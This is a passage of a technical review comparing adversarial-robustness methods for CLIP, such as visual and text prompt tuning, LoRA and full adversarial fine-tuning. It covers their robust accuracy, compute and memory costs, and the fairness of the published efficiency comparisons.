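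The same two papers allow a rough comparison with full adversarial fine-tuning. Every method in this comparison starts from standard CLIP, trains on ImageNet at ε = 1/255, and is tested on how well its robustness carries over to other datasets.

| What was trained | ImageNet images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All image-encoder weights (TeCoA) | All | 45.2% | 32.1% |
| Visual prompt | All | 46.6% | 25.2% |
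| FAP | 16 per class | 48.2% | 25.1% |

Full fine-tuning is about seven points more robust than a visual prompt trained on the same images, and only slightly less accurate on clean images. The TeCoA average includes ImageNet itself, which may raise the average a little.

Results at ε = 4/255 do not show this advantage. Zhou and colleagues report an average of 10.2% for FAP under the two main gradient attacks in AutoAttack. The TeCoA encoder with hand-written prompts scored 8.6% in tests by Li and colleagues, who used the full AutoAttack and a smaller ImageNet test set. At ε = 1/255, FAP fell from 25.1% under PGD to 17.4% under the same two AutoAttack attacks, so the PGD comparison probably overstates FAP's robustness. Testing both models under the same strong attack would settle which is more robust at each ε.

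LoRA can also start from standard CLIP because it changes the image encoder's weights, but it needs enough data to preserve clean accuracy. Ghiasvand and colleagues found that AdvCLIP-LoRA with one attack step reduced average clean accuracy by up to 22.6 points with one image per class, but by no more than 2.2 points with 16. AdvCLIP-LoRA's high robust accuracy still needs to be confirmed with AutoAttack.

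*Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) reports even larger gains over earlier prompt methods with CAPT, which trains prompts in both encoders and uses a frozen copy of CLIP to limit overfitting. On ImageNet, its reported average improvements over the previous best method are 16.91 points in clean accuracy and 7.51 in robust accuracy. At ε = 4/255, APT's shared prompt improved ImageNet clean accuracy by only about one point over a hand-written prompt on the same encoder. A less damaged starting encoder could explain part of CAPT's improvement, so the comparison is fair only if both methods start from the same encoder.

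### What if the attacker doesn't know the prompt?

An attack on CLIP usually pushes an image's embedding away from the embedding of the sentence for its correct class, such as "a photo of a dog". To do this accurately, the attacker needs to know the sentence. If the defender has replaced it with learned vectors, an attack that uses the original sentence pushes the image away from the wrong text embedding.

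Li and colleagues measured the effect by attacking APT's finished models with the learned prompt and with six other prompts, at ε = 4/255:

| Model | Attack uses the learned prompt | Attack uses another prompt |
|---|---|---|
| APT, shared vectors | 24.8% | 35.3% to 37.9% |
| APT, class-specific vectors | 27.1% | 42.0% to 44.2% |

Hiding the shared prompt makes the model look at least 10.5 points more robust. The apparent gain from training, measured against the 10.3% for hand-written prompts, rises from 14 points to 25. Hiding a hand-written prompt has much less effect. When Li and colleagues attacked one ordinary English prompt using another, accuracy was less than one point higher than under the strongest attack.

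AdvPT's main results depend on Zhang and colleagues' assumption that the attacker doesn't know about the tuned prompt. With ViT-L/14, AdvPT raised average accuracy under PGD-40 at ε = 16/255 from 29.9% to 52.2%.

The undefended model's score shows how weak this attack is. With a perturbation limit one-eighth as large (ε = 2/255), Schlarmann and colleagues reduced a CLIP model of the same size to 0.0% average accuracy. Under AutoAttack, AdvPT averaged about 15% to 17%, depending on the encoder.

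Zhang and colleagues also tested an attacker with no access to CLIP's weights, who creates the altered images using a different network. With ViT-B/16, AdvPT raised average accuracy under this attack from 50.3% to 59.6%, but it also raised clean accuracy from 66.8% to 77.0%. The attack lowered accuracy by about 17 points with or without AdvPT, so AdvPT made the model better at recognising the classes without making it more resistant to the attack.

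When Zhao and colleagues gave the attacker the prompt, in the test described earlier, AdvPT's gain was only 2.7 points on a robust encoder.

A company might be able to keep a prompt secret on its own servers, but if the model runs on users' devices, an attacker can read the prompt from the files. An attacker could also train a similar prompt on public images, which might restore much of the attack's strength.

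### How many tasks justify a robust encoder?

A robust encoder takes a lot of computation to train, but many tasks can share it. Let R be the computation needed to make the encoder robust, a the computation for one small adaptation and f the computation for one full adversarial fine-tuning from standard CLIP. For N tasks, sharing the encoder takes less computation when:

> R + N × a < N × f
>
> N > R / (f − a)

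If f is no larger than a, sharing never saves computation.

As an example, the estimates below cover the 11 datasets used by Li and colleagues, with their 16-image training runs, ViT-B/32 and the earlier pass counts. TeCoA takes 90 million F. The 11 training runs make 4.6 million image presentations in total, and the estimates assume the same number for every kind of adaptation.

| Plan for 11 tasks | Estimated computation |
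|---|---|
| One TeCoA run, then 11 linear layers | 122 million F |
| One TeCoA run, then 11 short full fine-tunings | 131 million F |
| One TeCoA run, then 11 shared text prompts | 188 million F |
| 11 TeCoA-sized fine-tunings from standard CLIP | 986 million F |
| 11 short full fine-tunings from standard CLIP | 42 million F |

If each task would otherwise need its own TeCoA-sized run, sharing an encoder saves computation from the second task onward. An average text prompt takes about 9 million F, so the two approaches need equal computation at 90 / (90 − 9), or about 1.1 tasks. For all 11 tasks, the shared encoder and prompts need about a fifth of the computation of separate runs.

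The result would change if a short full fine-tuning run from standard CLIP were enough for each task. Such a run would take about 4 million F on average, less than training a text prompt, so sharing an encoder and training prompts would never lower the total. Training linear layers instead would save about 0.8 million F per task over fine-tuning, so the shared encoder would break even at about 107 tasks. Short runs on 16 images per class may well fail to make standard CLIP robust, but this needs testing before the break-even number can be settled.

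Most of the saving in computation comes from sharing the robust encoder. Keeping it frozen afterwards saves little or none. Training 11 linear layers takes 9 million F less than 11 short full fine-tunings, and training 11 text prompts takes 57 million F more. The prompts' main advantage at that stage is that they need less storage. Full fine-tuning on so few images might also overfit or lose some of the encoder's general robustness.

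ΔCLIP breaks even on compute only after many more tasks, about 190 with linear layers for each task. Its adversarial pretraining took an estimated 16.7 billion F, about 186 times as much as a TeCoA-sized run on the same encoder. But ΔCLIP is far more robust than encoders made by short fine-tuning, so this compares models of very different quality.

For a team that can download a robust encoder, R is zero. The first task then requires only the computation for adaptation, although someone else has already done the adversarial training.

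## What do published efficiency comparisons hold equal?

Most published comparisons start every method from the same checkpoint and train it on the same images. Fewer also equalise the number of image presentations, the computation or the tuning effort. Reported savings are smallest in the comparisons that hold the most equal. LoRA saves 6% to 29% of training time when the data, epochs and attack steps are equal, while FAP's 97% saving comes from using about 1% of the images.

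Two recent papers recommend prompts as a less resource-intensive alternative to full fine-tuning, but neither reports training time, memory use or hardware in its main text. *Parameter-free and Accessible Prompt Learning to Enhance Adversarial Robustness* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PFPT, which adds ordinary words to the class sentences. *Stabilizing Cross-Modal Bidirectional Attribution* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced CBA-FAPT, which trains prompts inside both encoders, as FAP does.

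### Eight comparisons and their controls

"Same" means that the competing methods share the setting.

| Comparison | Starting checkpoint | Training images | Image presentations | Attack steps in training | Strongest test attack | Cost figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2026: ADAPT and other prompts | same | same | different (50 or 10 epochs) | 3 | AutoAttack | memory, hours and inference time on one GPU type |
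| Yu and colleagues, 2026: Comp-TGA and other full fine-tuning | same | same | not stated | 2, but doubtful for FARE | AutoAttack | memory and seconds per batch |
| Feng and colleagues, 2026: CBA-FAPT and other prompts | same | same | 5 or 10 epochs, as in earlier work | 2 | PGD-100 | none |
| Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025: PFPT and APT | same | same | not stated in the main text | 3 | PGD-100 | none in the main text |
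| Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025: CLIP detector and ResNet-18 | different | same | unclear | none | fixed attacks | parameters, epochs and relative time |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2024: FAP and visual prompts | same | different | different | 2 | two attacks from AutoAttack | parameters and days on one A40 |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2024: FullLoRA and full fine-tuning | same | same | same | 10 | AutoAttack | parameters and hours |
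| Ji and colleagues, 2024: AdvLoRA and full fine-tuning | same | same | same | 3 | PGD-3 | parameters, relative time and memory |

Only the last two rows compare a small addition with full adversarial fine-tuning on equal terms, and neither involves CLIP. Yuan and colleagues used image classifiers, and Ji and colleagues used BLIP.

### Equal parameter counts, unequal times

Yu and colleagues compared methods that all train the whole image encoder of ViT-B/32, so the number of tunable parameters is the same. The slowest method still takes more than 16 times as long per batch as the fastest. The robust accuracies are averages over 16 datasets at ε = 1/255.

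| Method | Memory | Seconds per batch | Accuracy under PGD-100 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean images | 6.6 GB | 0.21 | 7.05% | 0.25% |
| FARE | 9.8 GB | 0.25 | 18.25% | 19.78% |
| Plain adversarial fine-tuning | 10.9 GB | 0.60 | 28.83% | 28.28% |
| TeCoA | 12.9 GB | 0.65 | 28.06% | 26.55% |
| TGA-ZSR | 16.3 GB | 0.96 | 42.09% | 30.77% |
| PMG-AFT | 18.4 GB | 1.06 | 32.51% | 30.78% |
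| Comp-TGA | 16.3 GB | 1.10 | 44.46% | 31.41% |
| LAAT | 15.5 GB | 3.47 | 28.02% | 27.47% |

TGA-ZSR and Comp-TGA are Yu and colleagues' own methods. Both map which parts of the image match the class sentence, and penalise the encoder if its map differs from the original CLIP's. Comp-TGA refines the map with a second sentence, "This is not a photo of a [class]".

The penalty needs extra passes because the encoder being trained processes the clean image as well as the adversarial one, and the original CLIP also processes the clean image. By pass count, the computation rises from 7F to 11F, a factor of 1.6, which matches the factor measured for TGA-ZSR.

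FARE's training time is harder to explain. With two attack steps, FARE needs about 8F, compared with 3F for clean fine-tuning, yet it took only 19% longer. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a simpler design with no text processing, but removing the text encoder could explain only part of it, because FARE still has to attack every image.

The FARE run may have used a weaker attack or different settings. The resulting model was also much less robust than TeCoA, while Schlarmann and colleagues found the two about equally robust when they trained both with PGD-10. FARE's time of 0.25 seconds is therefore poor evidence that it takes less than half as long as plain adversarial fine-tuning.

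Yu and colleagues say their methods have a lower computational cost than PMG-AFT and LAAT. They support this by comparing their memory use with PMG-AFT's and their time with LAAT's. However, Comp-TGA takes 4% longer per batch than PMG-AFT and uses 5% more memory than LAAT.

They don't give the number of epochs, but they report three to four hours of training on an RTX 3090. Their training set, Tiny-ImageNet, has 100,000 images, or 782 batches of 128. At 1.10 seconds per batch, three to four hours would be enough for about 13 to 17 epochs.

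### ADAPT with as many parameters as FAP

Chen and colleagues noted that ADAPT has fewer tunable parameters than FAP, so they built a larger version, ADAPT-M, for a fair comparison. Like FAP, it trains tokens inside both encoders.

ADAPT-M matches FAP's parameter count only in the finished model. During training, it also has four decoys with their own tokens, so it trains more parameters than FAP.

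Chen and colleagues measured cost on Quadro RTX 8000 graphics cards, training on half of ImageNet's classes with 16 images per class. The epoch counts below come from their general setup, and the robust accuracies are against PGD-100 attacks at ε = 4/255.

| Prompt | Epochs | Memory | Hours | Inference per image | Robust, training classes | Robust, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 0 | – | 0 | – | 11.36% | 13.67% |
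| APT | 50 | 11.5 GB | 5.83 | 1.70 ms | 13.78% | 12.47% |
| ADAPT | 50 | 27.5 GB | 9.65 | 1.72 ms | 13.49% | 13.71% |
| FAP | 10 | 19.8 GB | 11.22 | 1.97 ms | 13.89% | 13.05% |
| ADAPT-M | 10 | 27.5 GB | 13.81 | 1.69 ms | 13.88% | 14.49% |

The comparison between ADAPT-M and FAP holds the size of the finished prompt equal, but training ADAPT-M takes 23% longer and uses 39% more memory. ADAPT-M is 1.4 points more robust on new classes.

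ADAPT takes 14% less time than FAP in total, and Chen and colleagues describe it as notably more efficient. The difference per image is much larger, because ADAPT trains for 50 epochs and FAP for only ten. With 8,000 images per epoch, ADAPT processes 400,000 images at about 87 milliseconds each, while FAP processes 80,000 at about 505 milliseconds each.

The two prompt designs should not differ that much. With a batch size of 32 for both, counting passes gives about 48F per image for ADAPT and 31F for FAP. FAP may have run with much smaller batches, which would spread the text encoder's computation over fewer images. Chen and colleagues kept each earlier method's original settings and do not list the batch sizes.

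ADAPT and APT are easier to compare because they use the same number of epochs. At a batch size of 32, ADAPT should take 1.75 times as long as APT based on the number of passes, and the measured ratio is 1.66. ADAPT takes longer because it runs the text encoder for a decoy as well as for the target prompt.

ADAPT also uses 16 gigabytes more memory than APT, although its two decoys occupy only 64 kilobytes at four bytes per number. Nearly all the extra memory must therefore hold activations in the text encoder. On DTD, which has only 47 classes, the difference falls to 0.4 gigabytes.

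FAP and ADAPT-M have the same layout once training ends, so their inference times should be equal, but FAP's measured time is 17% longer. A difference of that size between two other methods could also come from the code or the measurement.

### Do equal parameter counts make a fair match?

Li and colleagues gave their visual prompt a "prompt size of 52" so that it would have about as many parameters as APT's 8,192. If this meant a border 52 pixels wide around a 224-pixel image, the match would be badly wrong:

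> border: 3 × (224² − 120²) = 107,328 values
>
> square patch: 3 × 52² = 8,112 values

A square patch with a side of 52 pixels has 8,112 values, and it is the largest square that stays under 8,192, since a side of 53 would give 8,427. The stated match is therefore probably correct, with 52 as the side of a patch, although only the released code could confirm it.

The computation still differs. With three attack steps, training a visual prompt only on adversarial images takes 8F per image. Li and colleagues also trained theirs on the clean images, which adds 2F, for a total of 10F. At a batch size of 32, APT takes 8.5F per image on Oxford Pets and 48F on ImageNet.

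Zhao and colleagues also matched parameter counts when they compared several short text prompts with one long one. Two prompts of 16 vectors were 3.88 points more robust than one prompt of 32, and 4.56 points more accurate on clean images. Going from two short prompts to four doubled the text encoder's computation but added only 0.34 points of robustness. If they had matched computation instead, two prompts would have looked like the better choice.

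### PFPT searches for words

APT learns vectors that usually correspond to no real word, so using them requires access to the model's embedding layer. Zhou, Yang and colleagues wanted a defence that anyone could type after "a photo of a dog". PFPT chooses these words from CLIP's existing vocabulary:

1. The program puts random words after the class name and attacks the training images using the resulting sentences.
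2. For each word position, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of word and keeps the highest-scoring candidates.
3. It joins the best candidate from every position into one combination, the second-best into another, and so on.
4. It tries each combination and picks the one with the best score. The score rewards accuracy on the adversarial images and predictions on clean images that stay close to those of the original sentence.

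Zhou, Yang and colleagues call the method parameter-free because it stores no vectors. Sixteen words from CLIP's vocabulary take 32 bytes, compared with 16 kilobytes for APT's vectors. But storing the finished class embeddings takes the same space for either method.

The search still takes computation, because each combination in the last step needs its own forward pass through the text encoder for every class. Ten combinations, for example, take five times as much text computation as one APT update, not counting the gradients in the second step.

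Zhou, Yang and colleagues also changed APT for their comparison, replacing each learned vector with the nearest real word "for a fair comparison". The first three rows below are their results, and the last is what Li and colleagues reported for APT with its learned vectors intact. All are averages over the same 11 datasets, with a TeCoA encoder, 16 images per class and ε = 4/255.

| Prompt | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
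|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| APT, converted to words | 34.3% | 11.2% |
| PFPT | 37.6% | 13.8% |
| APT as trained | 51.1% | 20.2% |

The conversion is fair if the user can only type words, but it removes most of APT's benefit, so the result does not show that PFPT is more robust in general. PFPT produces words that people can copy and paste, but its robustness is 6.4 points lower and its clean accuracy is 13.5 points lower.

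### CBA-FAPT and the size of its gain

Feng and colleagues found that an attack on the image changes which parts of both the image and the text drive CLIP's prediction. CBA-FAPT estimates this influence at the last layer by combining how closely each part of the input matches the layer's summary token with how strongly each feature affects the final score. The loss penalises any difference between the clean and adversarial estimates.

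The method needs clean and adversarial passes, as FAP does, plus gradients for the influence maps. Those gradients require backpropagation only through the end of each encoder, so the extra computation is probably modest.

When Feng and colleagues trained on ImageNet and tested on all 11 datasets, CBA-FAPT averaged 24.69% robust accuracy and their run of FAP averaged 24.23%. Zhou and colleagues had reported 25.06% for FAP in what appears to be the same test. The two FAP results differ by 0.83 percentage points, which is more than CBA-FAPT's 0.46-point lead in Feng and colleagues' comparison.

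The gain is clearer on new classes from the same datasets, where CBA-FAPT reached 25.44% robust accuracy and FAP reached 21.86%. Much of this gain doesn't depend on the influence maps, because training on the ordinary classification loss for clean and adversarial images already gave 23.38%.

### Tuning effort

A new method often has settings that its designers tune for the experiment, while the older methods keep their published settings. ADAPT has four such settings. Chen and colleagues chart how each affects average accuracy over all 11 datasets, including the new classes, and the values they use are at or near those with the highest accuracy. If they used these charts to choose the values, they tuned ADAPT on test results, an advantage the older methods did not have.

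Yu and colleagues chose their settings more carefully, holding out a fifth of the training images for validation. But TGA-ZSR is very sensitive to these settings. Raising one weight from 0.08 to 0.09 cut average robust accuracy from 42.09% to 32.31%, just below PMG-AFT's 32.51%.

Searching for such a precise value adds to the total compute. Yu and colleagues report results for a grid of 16 combinations. If each combination took a full training run of three to four hours, the grid alone took 48 to 64 GPU-hours for one method.

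Older methods can also do badly because of poor tuning, as full fine-tuning seems to have done in the original FullLoRA comparison.

### The choice of test attack

The accuracy gained from the same resources depends on the attack used for testing. Comp-TGA leads PMG-AFT by 11.95 points under PGD-100 but by only 0.63 under AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues retuned Comp-TGA for AutoAttack, and the retuned version had a clean accuracy of 48.94% instead of 55.44%. Their overall score for Comp-TGA, which covers three attacks and clean images, combines the retuned version's AutoAttack result with the other version's higher clean accuracy.

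AutoAttack also weakens the case for ADAPT. On new classes, averaged over ten datasets, hand-written prompts kept 13.18% accuracy with no training, compared with 12.59% for ADAPT, 12.19% for FAP and 8.56% for APT. Only ADAPT-M did better, with 13.79%.

Chen and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack that uses the decoys to find the classes most easily confused with the right one. It lowered ADAPT's average robust accuracy from 27.48% to 23.62% on the training classes and from 15.65% to 13.66% on new ones. They used the attack only on ADAPT, so the results don't show how the other methods would rank under an equally strong attack.

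### Model sizes in the introduction and in the tests

Feng and colleagues justify prompt tuning by pointing to models approaching "hundreds of billions of parameters", but they run every experiment on ViT-B/32, which has about 150 million, less than a thousandth as many. Chen and colleagues cite the growing scale of image-text models, including one with 18 billion parameters, but the largest model they test is ViT-L/14, with 428 million.

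Their efficiency argument is stronger for large models than for the ones they tested. By the earlier byte counts, fully training an 18-billion-parameter model would take about 288 gigabytes for the weights, gradients and optimizer state, while frozen weights would take 36. At that size, training only a prompt or LoRA could reduce the number of GPUs needed from several to one.

Text prompts would also need less computation relative to full adversarial fine-tuning in large CLIP models, where the text encoder accounts for a smaller share of the total. With three attack steps, a text prompt's computation would approach 7F per image, 22% less than the 9F of full adversarial fine-tuning. The relative computation of text prompts is therefore close to its highest in tests on ViT-B/32, but these tests don't show whether prompts make very large models robust.

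### Costs at test time

Some defences avoid training and instead run each time someone submits an image. TTC uses the image encoder to compute a change to the image that counteracts a possible attack. TAPT (test-time adversarial prompt tuning) adjusts text and visual prompts during testing.

Yu and colleagues found TTC substantially slower than the other methods at test time but gave no figure. The nearest measurement is the 1.7 milliseconds per image that Chen and colleagues recorded for ordinary prompts. The estimates below start from that figure and assume that time rises in proportion to computation.

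Correcting the image in two steps takes two forward and two backward passes, and classifying the result takes one more forward pass. The total is 5F, or about 8.5 milliseconds.

Adjusting a text prompt for each image can take far longer. During training, all the images in a batch share the work of the text encoder. If every test image has its own text prompt, nothing can be shared. One adjustment on ViT-B/32 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take:

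> image encoder: 2F to adjust, then 1F to classify
>
> text encoder: 2 × 1,000 × 0.66F to adjust, then 1,000 × 0.66F to classify
>
> total: about 1,980F, or 3.4 seconds

With Oxford Pets' 37 classes, the total falls to about 76F, or 0.13 seconds. Storing embeddings would not help, because the prompt changes for every image. More adjustment steps or several altered copies of each image would add to the total.

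Whether a test-time defence takes less compute than adversarial training depends on how many images it processes. TeCoA takes an estimated 90 million F to train and adds nothing at test time. The two-step correction adds 4F per image, so it would reach the same total after about 22 million images. The text-prompt adjustment on ImageNet's classes would reach it after about 45,000, fewer than the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set.

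A test-time defence can still suit someone who checks few images or cannot retrain the model. TTC also keeps 62.73% clean accuracy, close to the original CLIP's 64.42%, but it offers little protection against AutoAttack.

### A comparison that would isolate the parameter count

Comparing a text prompt with full fine-tuning changes more than the number of parameters. It also changes where they are in the model and whether the text encoder has to run. LoRA offers a cleaner test, because raising its rank adds parameters without moving them. One possible experiment would be:

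1. Start from standard CLIP in one set of runs and from a TeCoA encoder in another, both with ViT-B/32.
2. Train LoRA at ranks 1, 4, 16 and 64 in every layer of the image encoder, then train all the weights. With the arrangement described earlier, the number of tunable parameters ranges from 0.15 million to 87 million.
3. Use the same loss, ten million image presentations and the same PGD-3 attack in every run. Compute only pixel gradients during the attack, and merge LoRA's matrices first.
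4. Give each setting ten short tuning trials on held-out training images, then three full runs with different random seeds.
5. Test on clean images and under PGD-100, AutoAttack and an adaptive attack, always with full knowledge of the model. Include the untrained starting checkpoint.
6. Report passes through each encoder, peak memory, hours on a named GPU and inference time.

If robustness rose with LoRA rank, the number of parameters would be the likely cause. If it stayed flat, LoRA could save storage and some memory without reducing robustness.

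The 30 full runs would take about 70 A100 GPU-hours of arithmetic at 30% of peak speed. Tuning trials, each a tenth as long as a full run, would add about 24 GPU-hours. Loading images and testing would add more, but a university group could probably afford the total.

A second experiment could give every method the same computation and let the number of presentations vary. These are estimates for ImageNet with ViT-B/32, three attack steps and a budget of 90 million F:

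| Trainable part | Computation per image | Presentations within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer after the encoder | 7F | 12.9 million |
| LoRA in every layer | 8F | 11.3 million |
| All weights of the image encoder | 9F | 10 million |
| Text prompt, batch size 512 | 9.6F | 9.4 million |
| Text prompt, batch size 32 | 48F | 1.9 million |

Comparing the methods at a fixed budget would show which one uses that budget best, but would not isolate the effect of parameter count, because the methods also differ in design.

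### Why authors may report less

Many authors aim to improve accuracy, and following the settings of earlier papers makes their results easier to compare. A parameter count is exact and the same on every machine, unlike training hours, which depend on the hardware and the code. The count is also the right measure for someone who needs to store a separate defence for each of many tasks.

Space is limited too. Chen and colleagues moved their cost analysis to an appendix because of the page limit.

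Training can also be a small part of an experiment's compute. PGD-100 takes about 201F per test image, or 1.6 million F for EuroSAT's 8,100 test images. That is nearly seven times what APT needs to train on 16 images per class. AutoAttack takes even longer, because one of its four attacks can make up to 5,000 forward passes on an image that the model keeps classifying correctly. A full set of controls would repeat this testing for each method, dataset and random seed.

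Researchers could report much of the missing information without running more experiments. They already know the batch size, number of epochs, number of attack steps and number of classes, which are enough to estimate the computation.
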